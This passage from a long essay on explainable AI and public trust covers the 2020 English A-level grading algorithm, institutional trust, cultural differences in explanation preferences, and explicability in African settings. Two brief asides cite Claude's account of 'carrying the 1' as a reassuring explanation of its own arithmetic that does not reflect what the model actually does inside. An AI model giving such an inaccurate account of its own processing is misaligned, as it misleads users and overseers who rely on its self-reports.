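The student ranked fourth could receive a short, clear and completely faithful explanation: the formula allowed three As, and her teachers ranked three people above her. She could also receive the counterfactual explanations that she would have got an A if her teachers had ranked her third, or if students in previous years, whom she may never have met, had done better. Unlike a loan applicant with missed payments, she cannot act on either. The student ranked first cannot get an A* under the formula, even if she is the best historian the school has ever had.

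The national results were similar to those of the invented class. Of 718,276 A-level grades, the formula lowered 35.6% by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more, a total of 39.1%, or about 281,000 grades. It raised 2.2% and left 58.7% unchanged. Even after these reductions, 27.6% of the grades were A or A*, slightly more than in 2019.

One reason for the small rise was that Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades for very small classes, which had too little history for the formula to be reliable. The smallest classes received their teachers' grades unchanged. Private schools have many small classes, and the share of their grades that were A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with 2.0 points in comprehensive schools and 0.3 in colleges for students over 16.

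### How an intelligible formula lost public trust

Ofqual had tried to explain all this in advance. In July 2020 it published a short film and a fact sheet, *Standardising grades in summer 2020*, which told schools in plain words that exam boards would set grades using a school's past results and its ranking of students. But it held back the precise details until results day because, as its chief regulator told schools in a *Letter to Heads of centre* (2020), some of them might otherwise have worked out their results early.

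Students received their grades on 13 August, and the reaction was furious. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Securing public confidence in algorithms* cites the headline "Futures sacrificed for the sake of statistics" and talk of a "mutant algorithm". On 17 August the authorities gave in and decided to use the teachers' grades instead. Students could keep the calculated grade if it was higher, according to FE News' *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

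One explanation for the collapse is that Ofqual had not been open enough. Robert Halfon, who chaired the House of Commons Education Committee, pointed out that his committee had asked for the model on 7 July so that the public could scrutinise it, but that Ofqual published it only with the results. In Research Live's *Statistics regulator to review exam results models*, a vice-president of the Royal Statistical Society blamed "the lack of transparency" for distressing thousands of students and threatening trust in statistics. The UK's official statistics regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation, later found in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) that Ofqual and its counterparts in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had not fully communicated their models' limits or exposed the models to enough outside technical criticism.

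Earlier publication would have given outside experts a chance to find faults, but it is less clear that it would have won the public over. The fact sheet had already said that a school's past results would count, and *GCSE and A level consultation outcomes and autumn exam series proposals* reports that 89% of respondents to Ofqual's consultation agreed with the model's aims. The respondents were not a cross-section of the public, but at least some people accepted the method in principle and turned against it when they saw what it did to particular students. The class that inspired Kizilcec's experiment had reacted in the same way. The Office for Statistics Regulation makes the related criticism that where the four regulators tested public acceptance, they asked mainly about how grades were calculated and not about the effect on individuals.

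Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, gave a different explanation to MPs in the Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020). He said the "fundamental mistake was to believe that this would ever be acceptable". He asked them to imagine 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A. All of them can reasonably consider themselves A-grade students. In a normal year, about 200 have a bad day in the exam and get a B. In 2020 nobody sat an exam, but the formula still had to give about 200 of them a B.

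Taylor's example shows why people could understand the formula and still not accept it. A student who has a bad day in an exam can connect the grade with something she did. The student ranked fourth in the invented class can see exactly why she got a B, but the only part of the explanation that concerns her work is her teachers' opinion of it. She could not challenge that opinion, because Ofqual had decided against appeals over a student's place in the ranking, arguing that nobody was better placed to judge than her teachers.

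Many people also thought the formula discriminated against poorer students, which the Office for Statistics Regulation regards as a key cause of the anger. The share of students from lower socioeconomic groups who received a C or above was 10.4 percentage points lower than under their teachers' grades, compared with 8.3 points lower for those from higher groups. Michelle Meadows, Ofqual's director for strategy and research, replied that only the final grade affects a student's life, and that the final results for different groups had changed no more than in previous years. These claims can both be true if teachers' grades for poorer students had been further above the usual results. Taylor added that the formula had reduced private schools' advantage compared with the teachers' grades. These points are easily overlooked in a public argument, because a family can see that the formula lowered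 a grade but not how the gaps between groups would have looked without it.

The case has no comparison group, and an opaque system that lowered the same grades might have caused as much anger or more. Disputes between ministers and Ofqual over appeals in the days after the results must also have damaged trust, and the stakes were extremely high. So the case shows that intelligibility is not enough for public trust, but it doesn't show that intelligibility harms trust. The four UK nations used different formulas, and all four formulas lost public confidence, so the trouble is unlikely to have come from a peculiarity of the English one.

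The loss of trust was also at least partly warranted. Ofqual's tests found that, if the teachers' rankings were correct, the formula was about as consistent as ordinary exam marking. But Taylor told MPs that Ofqual had known from the start that the formula would be far less accurate than exams. Ofqual had also known that the formula would fail some outstanding students at schools with weak records, and had not found a reliable way to identify them in advance. People who objected to a student's grade depending on strangers who had attended the same school had understood the formula correctly. The explanation gave them a good reason to distrust it, just as the asthma graph gave doctors a good reason to distrust the pneumonia model.

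The schools' own grades, which replaced the formula's, were harder to explain. Thousands of schools had each decided grades in their own way, without common training, and nobody could give a general account of how they had done it. Yet when the education secretary announced the arrangements for 2021, he promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms".

### Trust in whoever inspects the system

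In an ordinary year, experts set the marks needed for each A-level grade using statistics and their own judgment. The Office for Statistics Regulation observes that the public may not understand this process well, but has confidence in it because it is long established. If so, an explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to trust a grading system, and their trust must come from something else.

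Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that public trust in AI comes from institutions. They object that most research on trust in AI assumes a user who chooses a particular system and can judge it. Members of the public rarely choose the AI systems that affect them, often don't know they are subject to them, and couldn't assess each one however good the explanations were. People deal with other complicated parts of modern life by trusting that someone competent is in charge.

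Knowles and Richards therefore think the public can only trust or distrust "AI-as-an-institution". By this they mean the whole arrangement of rules and enforcement around AI, not the companies that make it. Drawing on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, they name three things that such an arrangement needs:

- People must share an understanding of what signs of trustworthiness mean, as they understand a doctor's white coat.
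- The institution must have norms, and the public must see it punish those who break them.
- Somebody must have the power to enforce the norms, and other parts of the institution must keep that power in check.

For AI, this would mean that developers document their systems in a standard form that outside auditors can read. The auditors would decide whether each system is acceptable, and their decisions would build up into something like case law. Regulators would publicly withdraw harmful systems. The public would not read the documents, but would know that someone with the right skills could read them and act on what they found.

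On this account, public explanations of how AI systems work have "no direct role" in promoting public trust. Knowles and Richards go further and suggest that such explanations could reduce trust, because they imply that people must check the systems for themselves.

The main argument is persuasive, and it fits some earlier cases. Several jurors in Manchester and Coventry were content with an unexplained kidney match because a doctor would remain responsible for the patient. Atf and Lewis describe a study of a tool that calculated the carbon footprints of residents in a district of Vienna. The residents appreciated the detailed explanation of its calculations, but they trusted the tool mostly because they knew researchers had built it, rather than a company that wanted to make money.

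In 2020 Ofqual designed the A-level grading formula itself, so the public had no separate inspector to turn to. Taylor told MPs that, instead of regulating exam boards as usual, Ofqual was in effect building a national grading system with them and the Department for Education. Knowles and Richards can reasonably say that this is what happens when the body that should check a system also designs it. Otherwise the case would seem to count against the institutional account, because England had an established regulator with technical expertise and a legal duty to maintain public confidence, and it lost that confidence in a few days.

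Their account fits less well with what happened next. The authorities withdrew the grades, MPs questioned those responsible in public, and an independent regulator investigated and published its findings. This is much of what Knowles and Richards recommend. But ministers promised not to use an algorithm the next year, rather than growing more confident that someone would catch bad ones, and the Office for Statistics Regulation worried that other public bodies would avoid statistical models altogether. Perhaps catching faults builds trust in institutions only if it happens before people are hurt.

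The institutional account also explains felt trust better than warranted trust. An audit office can look impressive and still miss serious faults, and the public would find the auditors as hard to judge as the systems. Knowles and Richards acknowledge some of this danger when they warn that companies could use documentation to whitewash their AI, but they argue that trying to earn public trust pushes institutions to deserve it. That is plausible where journalists, courts and rival experts can expose failures, but a regulator that nobody watches could gain trust through publicity alone.

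### Technical and social explanations

Researchers can test the claim that explaining a system's inner workings reduces public trust, because it is a claim about how people react. Frens Kroeger, Slocombe and colleagues came close to testing it in *Social Explainability of AI*. Knowles and Richards had taken part of their theory from Kroeger's earlier work on trust in institutions. Kroeger and his colleagues point out that most passengers board a plane without understanding how it flies or knowing the pilot, because they trust the system that regulates aviation. A "social explanation" tells people about such a system. For AI, the researchers worked with users to write explanations about outside certification, data security and privacy.

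The researchers compared social explanations with technical ones and with a combination of the two. The result depended on how comfortable people were with digital technology. Those with high digital literacy trusted a system more when they received more technical information. Those with low digital literacy trusted it least when they received only a technical explanation, and social explanations worked best for them. Across all participants, the combination appeared to work better than the social explanation alone.

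These results only partly support what Knowles and Richards suggest. Technical explanations can put people off, but mainly those likely to find them hard to follow, and others want more of them. The results also fit Kizilcec's study, where the news that someone had corrected for unfair markers may have reassured students more than the technical content of the procedural text did.

But a social explanation can mislead as easily as a technical one. A sentence about certification will reassure a reader whether the certifier spent a month or an afternoon examining the system, just as Claude's account of carrying the 1 reassures a reader who cannot see inside the model. The plane passenger's trust is warranted because investigators actually examine crashes and regulators ground unsafe aircraft. A bank's certificate gives a rejected applicant good reason for trust only if the certifier could have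 withheld it.

### What the inspectors need

A certifier has to find out what a system does before it can refuse a certificate for a good reason. Knowles and Richards accept this. They say that an AI system should not be part of decision-making if nobody can explain to the relevant experts how it reaches a decision, and that regulation depends on records an auditor can interpret. Their argument therefore requires inspectors, rather than the public, to understand the system.

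The A-level formula shows how useful an intelligible system is to an inspector. Before any student received a grade, anyone with the formula and a list of class sizes could have predicted that private schools would gain from the rule about small classes. They could also have seen that the best student at a school with no recent A* might be unable to get one. If Ofqual had published the details when the MPs asked, critics would have had more than a month to raise both points. If the grades had come from a neural network, an auditor could still have found the private schools' advantage by comparing results, but would probably have missed the problem for outstanding students at such schools.

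An inspector may also lack facts that the person affected knows, such as that the bank's applicant had already repaid the loan. A student might know that her school's results had been poor for two years because it had no permanent history teacher, and that it had since hired one. Ofqual planned to let schools appeal if their past results were weak evidence for the current year, but neither she nor her school could have thought to make that argument without knowing that the formula relied on those results. Explaining the formula to her may not increase her trust in it, but it would help her see which facts to report to someone who can correct the grade.

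## A fitness adviser in two cultures: how norms of communication change what needs explaining

A fitness app sets a runner a target of 22 km for the week, and she wants to know why. The app could display "I think you are ready for 22 km", which refers to a judgment the app has supposedly made, or "Runners who average 20 km a week usually move up to 22", which refers to what other people in her position do.

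This app is invented, but *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) discusses a real program that recommends exercises. One of its messages was "Wiski thinks your current level matches that of this exercise!" Peters and Carman call this an internalist explanation, because it explains behaviour by what goes on inside the agent. An externalist explanation refers to the agent's situation or role, or to social norms. In their externalist version of the message, users are told that the exercise suited most other users at the same level.

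People explain behaviour by internal causes, such as character, or by external ones, such as circumstances. A nurse might help a patient because she is kind or because it is her job, and a man might rob a bank because he is greedy or because he is destitute. Peters and Carman argue that culture affects which kind of explanation people prefer, and that AI researchers have mostly offered everyone the internalist kind. If they are right, an explanation that increases trust in Germany might not do so in Korea, and the public trust that Floridi and colleagues expect from explicability would depend on the country.

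### Whom the researchers asked

Peters and Carman searched three databases for studies in which researchers showed people explanations of AI decisions and asked for their reactions. They analysed 206, published between 2012 and July 2022. In 193 of them (93.7%), the researchers showed no awareness that people from other cultures might react differently.

Ninety-nine of the studies did not report where their participants came from. Peters and Carman sorted the other 107 by whether the participants were from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries ("Western" for short), and by whether the researchers drew conclusions about people they had not studied.

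| Participants | Studies | Generalised beyond the people studied |
|---|---|---|
| Only Western | 87 | 63 |
| Only non-Western | 9 | 5 |
| Both | 11 | 7 |
| Total | 107 | 75 |

The United States appeared in 53 of the studies, China in five and India in four. Researchers who generalised had not studied a wider range of countries than those who didn't generalise.

The figure of 75 is less serious than it looks, because Peters and Carman counted a study as generalising if it contained a single unqualified claim, such as that "users are more interested in solutions to errors" than in why the errors happened. Many researchers write like this out of habit. Peters and Carman accept that some of the generalisations may be true. They object that the researchers gave no reason to think that people everywhere want the same explanations, and the figure of 193 is better evidence for that objection.

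The review also shows that researchers had done little to test the alternative. Of the 206 studies, 183 focused on explanations of a model's internal workings, such as how much each input counted. Only seven considered explanations that referred to social rules, contexts or functions, and none compared people's reactions to internalist and externalist explanations. Readers of literature reviews would hardly have noticed the gap, because 28 of the 34 reviews that Peters and Carman examined did not mention that culture might matter.

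Peters and Carman read only papers in English, so they may have missed relevant work by Chinese researchers, and they had to use a participant's country to stand for culture. Still, they found a large imbalance toward Western participants. The 90 studies that Atf and Lewis combined come from much the same field and years, so the weak correlation they found between explainability and trust may also describe mainly Western participants.

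Recruiting people elsewhere is not especially hard. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) asked 634 people in the United States, Germany and Australia and 205 in China to choose repeatedly between AI systems with different traits.

### From explaining people to explaining software

The case for a cultural difference rests on psychological studies of how people explain human behaviour. Researchers compared Americans with people in India in 1984 and with people in China in 1994, and others studied participants in Korea and Saudi Arabia. According to Peters and Carman, Americans tended to explain behaviour by a person's character, attitudes or beliefs, while the other groups referred more to social norms, economic circumstances or the difficulty of a task. In many Pacific societies, people expect one another not to speculate in public about what someone else is thinking.

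Several research groups found the same pattern in different countries, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one experiment. But the studies varied the country and the task, so they are not exact replications, and the size of the difference remains uncertain. Many of them also date from the 1980s and 1990s, before psychologists commonly registered their predictions in advance, so studies that failed to find the pattern may have gone unpublished.

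To apply these studies to AI, Peters and Carman have to infer that people who explain a robbery by poverty will also want externalist explanations of software. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this, and there is reason to doubt it. In their review, a chart showing how heavily missed payments counted against a loan applicant would be internalist, because it describes how the model decides. But missed payments are part of the applicant's circumstances, so someone who thinks circumstances matter might find the chart satisfactory.

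Some of Peters and Carman's proposed rewordings also change very little. One replaces "ShapeBot knows" with a statement about ShapeBot's task. A Western user might prefer the second wording too, because software has tasks and probably doesn't know anything. Peters and Carman cite a study in which non-Western participants emphasised that virtual agents are artificial, while Western participants emphasised how human the agents seem. If non-Western users did dislike "Wiski thinks", the reason could be how they view machines rather than how they explain people's behaviour.

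Other rewordings change what the user is told. AIhub's *Understanding AI outputs* (2024), a plain-language summary of the research, describes a program's diagnosis of flu that comes with an externalist explanation: the patient has a fever, a sore throat and a headache, and the program learned from the criteria for diagnosing flu. The summary compares this to explaining why a driver stopped at a traffic light by citing the rules of the road. A patient can check the diagnostic criteria against her symptoms, but she couldn't if the program displayed only its confidence.

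A change of this kind can also make an explanation false. Suppose the fitness app takes the runner's average over three weeks and adds 10%. She ran 18, 20 and 22 km, so the average is 20 km and the new target is 22 km. The message about what other runners usually do would be untrue, or true only by luck, because the app has no information about other runners. A developer who wants to offer an externalist explanation must first check whether the program works in a way that supports it.

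### Thinking styles and a household robot

Kopecká (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed studying how culture relates to AI explanations by looking at how individuals think. Psychologists distinguish an analytic style, in which people focus on individual objects and their properties, from a holistic style, in which they attend to the whole scene and the relationships within it. In the studies that Peters and Carman cite, Western participants were more analytic and East Asian participants more holistic.

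In *Preferences for AI Explanations Based on Cognitive Style and Socio-Cultural Factors*, Kopecka, Such and Luck (2024) tested explanations from AI agents in four scenarios, including managing diabetes and making pancakes. An agent could explain an action by its goal or by a belief about the world. Holistic thinkers tended to prefer explanations that cited goals, while analytic thinkers tended to prefer ones that cited beliefs. Preferences also varied with gender, religious beliefs, education and political party. Two people from the same town can differ in all of these, so a designer who knew only a user's nationality would lack much of the information relevant to choosing an explanation.

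The three researchers followed this with a larger test of robot explanations, *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, also published in 2024. They showed 468 people in the UK descriptions of 28 things a household robot had done, each with one explanation, and asked them to rate how useful the explanation was from 1 to 7. When the robot had prepared a meal, for instance, the belief explanation was "It was close to a usual mealtime." Other explanations gave the robot's goal, combined the goal with the belief, or just restated the action.

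Each participant rated seven explanations of each type, so the total for a type could range from 7 to 49:

| Explanation | Median total |
|---|---|
| Goal and belief together | 42 |
| Belief only | 38 |
| Goal only | 36 |
| Action restated | 20 |

The combined explanation ranked first, or tied for first, with 64% of participants. Thinking style made much less difference, and its effect had no consistent direction, so knowing only that a user was a "holistic thinker" would not have predicted which way her preference went. People who tend to see behaviour as the product of a person and a situation together, one form of holistic thinking, found the combined explanations more useful relative to the restated action (about 1.5 points per unit on the scale for that tendency). People who attend to the whole scene, another form, found them less useful (about 1.2 points per unit).

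In theory, holistic thinkers should like belief explanations, because beliefs describe the situation, but an earlier study by Kopecka and colleagues had found the opposite. They therefore predicted an association between holistic thinking and liking belief explanations, but did not predict its direction.

The mealtime example also shows how hard it is to tell internalist explanations from externalist ones. Kopecka and colleagues treat "It was close to a usual mealtime" as the robot's belief, which would make it internalist. But the sentence mentions only the time of day, so a reader could just as well take it as describing the robot's circumstances.

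The participants judged usefulness from written descriptions, and nobody checked whether they understood the robot better or could tell when it had made a mistake. Kopecka and colleagues also warn against applying their findings outside the UK, a caution that Peters and Carman found missing in most of the field. Still, the study suggests that designers may not have to choose between the runner's two messages, because the app can display both if they are true and short.

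### An explanation answers somebody's question

Culture could also affect explanations through the rules of conversation. When the runner asks "Why 22 km?", she may want to know why the target has gone up, why it has not gone up further, or why she should run rather than cycle. An excellent answer to one of these questions may be useless for another.

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed in the 1970s that people in conversation expect each other to follow maxims. Two of these are quantity, which means giving as much information as the purpose requires and no more, and relevance, which means keeping to the point. If the runner asks why the target has gone up, it is relevant that she coped well with 20 km. She does not need to hear that running strengthens the heart, because she already knows that, though a beginner might not.

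Listeners also draw conclusions when a speaker seems to break a maxim, for example by leaving out something expected or adding something unnecessary. If a professor writes in a letter of reference only that a student is punctual and has neat handwriting, readers will assume that the professor could find nothing better to praise.

By Gaszczyk's definition in *Helping others to understand*, a proper explanation must put its audience in a position to understand. An expert explaining evolution to a child may simplify, and even say things she believes are false. Gaszczyk thinks such an explanation can still be proper because the child gains some real understanding.

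That seems right for a biology lesson, but it is riskier when the listener will act on the false part, as the bank's applicant would if she believed the letter about her missed payments.

Kopecká points out that after an explainer selects the important causes and passes them on, the listener still has to fit them into her existing picture of the system, and culture may affect how she does this. AI researchers have learned much about explanation from Tim Miller's influential survey of social science, but Kopecká says they assume its principles hold for everyone.

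#### Can people explain what nobody can see into?

In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, Esposito (2023) treats explanation as communication and notes that people explain their decisions every day without giving anyone access to their brains. Following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, Esposito argues that thoughts never pass from one person to another. Each listener builds her own understanding from what the speaker communicates, and an explanation succeeds if she understands enough "to respond, object, elaborate".

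On this view, a post-hoc explanation can make an opaque system understandable while leaving it opaque. It restates what the system has done in terms that suit the person asking, so different people get different explanations. Developers don't have to make the system less accurate to provide them. Esposito thinks critics who demand more apply a double standard, since they accept explanations from people whose minds they can't inspect.

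Esposito's account allows for wide cultural differences, but its standard for the explanation's content is too low. Esposito accepts that the information in an explanation will usually differ from the information the machine used. Claude's story about carrying the 1 would therefore count as a successful explanation, since anyone could respond or object to it. Suppose the app tells the runner that it raised her target because she slept well, when it only added 10%. She can object that she slept badly, but her sleep didn't affect the target.

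The comparison with people is also incomplete, because a colleague who blames a late train usually knows whether she is telling the truth, and others may be able to catch a lie by checking the timetable. Esposito wants explanations to let people contest what a machine has done. Such an explanation may simplify the process, but it must correctly identify what determined the outcome. The Court of Justice required this in CK's case.

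### What can go unsaid

A speaker can leave more unsaid when the listener shares more background. The American anthropologist Edward T. Hall used this idea to compare cultures in his 1976 book *Beyond Culture*. In high-context communication, people leave much of the meaning to shared background, while in low-context communication they put most of it into words. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) gives Japan as an example of a high-context culture and the United States as a low-context one. Peters and Carman mention research on robots that give advice, in which "Drink water" would be direct and "Drinking water may alleviate headaches" indirect.

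Together, Hall's distinction and Grice's maxim of quantity imply that an explanation can be complete in one setting and inadequate in another. Suppose the runner's coach of ten years sends her the message "22 this week". She knows that he always raises the distance after a good month, and that he would have asked about her knee if he had been worried, so he doesn't need to explain the number, though a new coach would.

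Now suppose the old coach sends her a full page of reasons. She might wonder whether he thinks she has stopped trusting him, or whether he wants something in writing in case she gets hurt. This is an inference from Grice's point that listeners look for a motive when someone says more than necessary. The experiments in this section did not measure whether a detailed explanation of an AI system makes anyone feel distrusted. Knowles and Richards suspected that public explanations of AI have a related effect.

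Applying the argument to software requires a further, weaker inference. The runner and her coach can leave things unsaid because they share ten years of history, but she has no such history with an app she installed yesterday. Someone used to relying on shared background might therefore need more explanation from the app than other users do.

The evidence Peters and Carman collected fits this possibility better than the idea that people in high-context cultures want less said. In one study, Koreans preferred to have more contextual information than Americans did when explaining behaviour. In another, Malaysians preferred more detailed explanations of unclear situations than Americans did. Neither study was about AI or tested Hall's theory directly. But a company that shortened its explanations for Korean users because Korea is a "high-context culture" could easily make them worse.

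Critics of Hall's scheme object that he relied largely on observation and anecdote and ranked whole nations without measuring how their people communicate. Sakai and colleagues find the scheme useful, but say that direct evidence for the difference in emails has been limited despite decades of research built on the scheme. It also treats nations as more uniform than they are. Two surgeons in Chicago who have operated together for years may need only a glance to understand each other, while two strangers drawing up a contract in Tokyo will spell everything out. Peters and Carman similarly warn that dividing the world into individualist and collectivist cultures can stereotype people, though they use the division themselves.

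The coach example depends only on the claim that people who share more background can say less, which applies to families, professions and workplaces as much as to countries.

### Emails to the boss

In September 2026, Sakai and colleagues published a test of the supposed contrast between Japan and the United States. They had 86 Japanese and 89 American full-time workers write three emails to an imagined boss, each in their own language, to ask for a favour, disagree with a decision and refuse an assignment. Participants wrote the first email unaided. For the other two, they could start from an AI draft, which was in a high-context style for one email and a low-context style for the other.

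The researchers counted signs of indirectness and politeness, such as apologies and polite forms of request, and worked out the number per 100 words. Without AI, the Japanese workers used significantly more of them. The drafts then changed how both groups wrote:

| Workers | Change with low-context draft | Change with high-context draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

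Both groups moved furthest when the draft was in the other culture's style. A simple explanation is that they kept most of the draft. On average, between 87% and 95% of the words in the finished emails came from it. Anyone who sends a draft almost unchanged ends up close to its style, so people whose own style is further from the draft's move more. An unfamiliar style may therefore not be especially persuasive.

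The groups were also not quite comparable. The analysis covers only people who asked for both drafts, which 96.6% of the Japanese workers did but only 64.0% of the Americans, so it largely leaves out the Americans who disliked AI writing most. The researchers also chose the drafts that differed most in style, so everyday AI tools might have smaller effects.

The study is good evidence that Japanese and American workers write differently to a boss, but weaker evidence for the argument about explanation. Hall's distinction concerns how much people leave unsaid, while the researchers mostly counted things people add, such as apologies, which make an email longer. The study does not show that a Japanese reader needs fewer reasons than an American one, and the researchers did not measure whether anybody trusted the drafts.

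It does suggest that developers should not treat a lack of complaints as approval. The workers kept most of a draft even when its style was foreign to them, so users might also accept an explanation that suits them badly. Developers may not even have chosen the explanation's style. When the researchers generated candidate drafts with three language models, those from Japanese prompts averaged 10.5 markers per 100 words and those from English prompts 7.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 7.3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 10.3, so a company that used such a model to write its explanations could change their tone by switching supplier.

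### The same reasons in a different style

Two of the drafts in the experiment are requests for three days off. They differ greatly in style but give nearly the same reasons. In the low-context draft, the writer says that missing the event is "truly not an option". In the high-context one, the writer apologises repeatedly and calls the request selfish. In both, the writer explains that a close friend is getting married on Saturday, that the invitation to join the wedding party came late, that the request goes against the boss's usual policy, and that the writer will hand over urgent work.

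The same separation is possible for AI. Suppose the runner has an injured knee. The app bases her target only on the distances she has run, so it ignores the injury. She needs to be able to find this out whether she lives in Osaka or Ohio, because the knee will hurt in either place. Neither of the messages at the start of this section includes this information. A developer could carefully choose the right message for each country and still leave injured users unaware that the target ignores their injuries.

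The studies described here did not examine whether people in different cultures need different facts to use a system safely or contest a decision. There is reason to expect that they mostly don't, because the facts a person needs depend on what the decision can do to her and what she can do about it. The applicant whose bank counted a repaid loan needs to know that it did, whether its letter is direct or indirect.

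The facts someone has to state can vary more than the facts they have to make available. In a country where everyone knows that banks consult a central credit register, a refusal letter might reasonably leave that out. Where people have never heard of the register, the bank has to mention it, or the applicant won't know where to look for a mistake.

Style can also determine whether a reader learns a fact she needs. An indirect version of the warning might read "Some runners find it helpful to rest an injured knee". This is polite and true, but the runner wouldn't learn from it that the app has ignored her injury. She might even assume the app had considered it. "This target may not suit every runner, as it is based only on distance" is still fairly gentle and includes the fact she needs. Anyone who adapts an explanation for another culture should check that such facts are still clear, ideally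 by asking readers what they think the system took into account.

A company also has to consider whether people will ask. The Japanese workers tried harder than the Americans to soften a disagreement with a superior. If they feel the same reluctance towards a bank or a hospital, which the experiment did not test, a right to an explanation on request would help them less than it helps people who complain readily. The bank could offer its reasons without being asked. That might conflict with the idea that unrequested detail signals distrust, but a letter sent to every applicant is less likely to seem like a comment on any one of them.

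Differences in communication style therefore give little reason to make different facts available in each country, though differences in values might give a better one. The runner wants to know what the target means for her own body. Some African proposals for AI ethics recommend judging a decision by what it does to a family or a village, and people who judge this way may need facts about a system that no explanation addressed to a single user would contain.

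## Should AI research in Africa adopt the principle?

Very few Africans have helped to write the international frameworks for ethical AI. In *Should we trust machines?*, Mary Carman and Benjamin Rosman point out that this might not matter if the values in those frameworks applied everywhere, but that it is not clear they do. Carman is a philosopher and Rosman a computer scientist, both at the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa. They are wary because outsiders have a history of imposing their values on Africa, but they still argue for adopting the principle of explicability there.

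Their example of a value that may not transfer well is respect for autonomy, which AI4People took from medical ethics. Critics say it does not adequately reflect the communitarian values common across Africa, which give the community more weight and the individual less. *Decolonisation and Self-Regulation as Alternative Paths to Data Science Health Research Governance* reports several versions of this criticism. Jegede argues that health researchers who disregard the community may fail to get properly informed consent. Visagie and colleagues want social scientists in rural African communities to take account of collective autonomy.

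Floridi and colleagues valued explicability partly because it helps people make informed choices. A village that decides together whether to join a study needs to know what it is agreeing to, just as a single patient does. So the criticism affects who should get the explanation, and perhaps what it should contain, more than whether anyone should get one. The principle's European origin is also not a good reason to reject it. Barugahare (2018), in *African bioethics*, warns that suspicion of Western motives can lead people to reject everything Western and accept everything traditional without examining either.

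### Why explicability might also make systems work better

Carman and Rosman think the principle can help researchers develop AI that is sensitive to African interests and values, and can also help with the technical work. Choosing which features a model uses and what it learns to predict usually takes knowledge of the problem. They give the example that mobile phone records can be used to estimate how many people live in an area before and after a disaster, but vulnerable people are less likely to have phones. Similarly, software that identifies buildings in images will probably do worse where people build with different materials.

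An invented case shows how explicability could help. A town and a group of villages each have 1,000 inhabitants. In the town 800 people use a phone, and in the villages 300 do. A program estimates population by dividing the number of phone users by 0.55, on the assumption that 55% of people everywhere use a phone. This gives about 1,455 people for the town and 545 for the villages. The total is correct, so checking it would not reveal the error. After a flood, an agency that relied on these figures would send the town well over twice as much food as the villages. Anyone from the villages who learned that the program counts phone users could see the mistake without knowing any statistics.

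This argument does not depend on a disputed value, since an engineer who cares only about accuracy has the same reason to explain the program to the villagers. But it supports explaining systems to people with relevant local knowledge, not to everyone. Explanations also would not necessarily increase trust, since the villagers would rightly trust this program less after hearing how it works. Despite their article's title, Carman and Rosman do not predict whether explanations would increase public trust.

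### Herders, currency dealers and a savings group

Many people in Africa already use AI systems that nobody near them can explain. *A Global South Perspective on Explainable AI* (Effoduh, 2024) draws on interviews with 255 people, mostly in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa. Foreign developers had built most of the systems, and hardly any of the users Effoduh describes had received an explanation.

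Some Kenyan herders used an app that diagnoses cattle from photographs, and it often labelled their Boran and Sahiwal cows undernourished. These breeds are naturally lean because they walk long distances to graze, but the app's template for a healthy weight resembled larger Western breeds. The herders suspected that the app did not suit their animals but could not confirm it. An explanation could have helped them tell real hunger from errors caused by the template, though Effoduh accepts that it would not have repaired the model. They might then have adjusted how much they trusted each diagnosis.

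Some currency dealers in Nigeria's capital who used an app to forecast black-market exchange rates wished they knew who had built it, so that they could mention the developers' reputation when customers asked where the forecasts came from. This is closer to asking who is responsible for the system than how it works.

Effoduh's credit-scoring example is the chama, an informal savings and lending group common in Kenya. Members pay regularly into a shared fund. Effoduh found no credit-scoring tool in sub-Saharan Africa that could account for the reliability people show by taking part.

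Suppose a market trader in Nairobi has paid into her chama every month for six years, and a lender's imported model refuses her a loan. She might be told, truthfully, that she was refused because she has no credit history. A counterfactual explanation might add, also correctly, that she would have got the loan if she had repaid two bank loans. She would not learn from either explanation that the model has no information about her chama. Effoduh recommends that developers state at the outset which financial culture a model's training comes from. This would be too obvious to mention where everyone uses banks, but it may be the most useful part of the explanation for the trader, because it gives her a reason to show the lender her chama's records.

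### When the explanation is for a community

Unlike the trader, a villager has no decision of her own to ask about, because the program that counted phones made no decisions about individuals. A counterfactual explanation, that the estimate would have risen by about two people if she had owned a phone, would be of little use to her. The villages need to know that the program counts 1,000 of their people as 545.

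Cheon includes groups among decision-recipients. In 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, a regional human rights body, resolved to study how AI systems should take account of African norms and values. Effoduh describes the goal as AI that whole communities, not only individuals, can understand.

Somebody, perhaps an elected council or a chief, then has to ask about the system on the community's behalf, and the choice of who asks affects which questions get asked. In *Towards a Praxis for Intercultural Ethics in Explainable AI*, Okolo (2023) warns researchers about differences of power within communities, for instance by age, caste, gender and religion, and between communities and researchers. Okolo's approach borrows from intercultural ethics, in which people from different cultures negotiate norms for dealing with each other. Researchers would design explanations with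 the people who will use them, study what ideas such as trust and privacy mean locally, address inequalities of power, and test the results in real settings, which is much more work for a developer than translating a finished explanation into Swahili.

A community's claim to an explanation should add to the individual's claim, not replace it. If only the men of a village question a lender, they may never ask why its model ignores the savings groups that women run. A trader who is refused a loan may also prefer that her relatives not hear the reason.

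Whoever answers should be someone the community can go back to with more questions, which rules out most of the distant developers Effoduh's interviewees depended on.

An applicant has understood a refusal reasonably well if she can tell whether it rests on a mistake and what might change it. It is harder to say when a community has understood. Villagers can share the work, and it may be enough if most people know that the program counts phones, a few can check its figures, and everyone else can question those few. Knowles and Richards recommend a similar division of labour between the public and expert auditors. Villagers may find it easier to judge a neighbour's honesty than an auditor's, though perhaps not a neighbour's competence.

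### Explainers modelled on griots

Effoduh proposes that people do some of the explaining. In countries such as Mali and Senegal, griots have for centuries preserved their communities' history and interpreted it through music and storytelling. Griot-like explainers would similarly interpret the output of AI systems.

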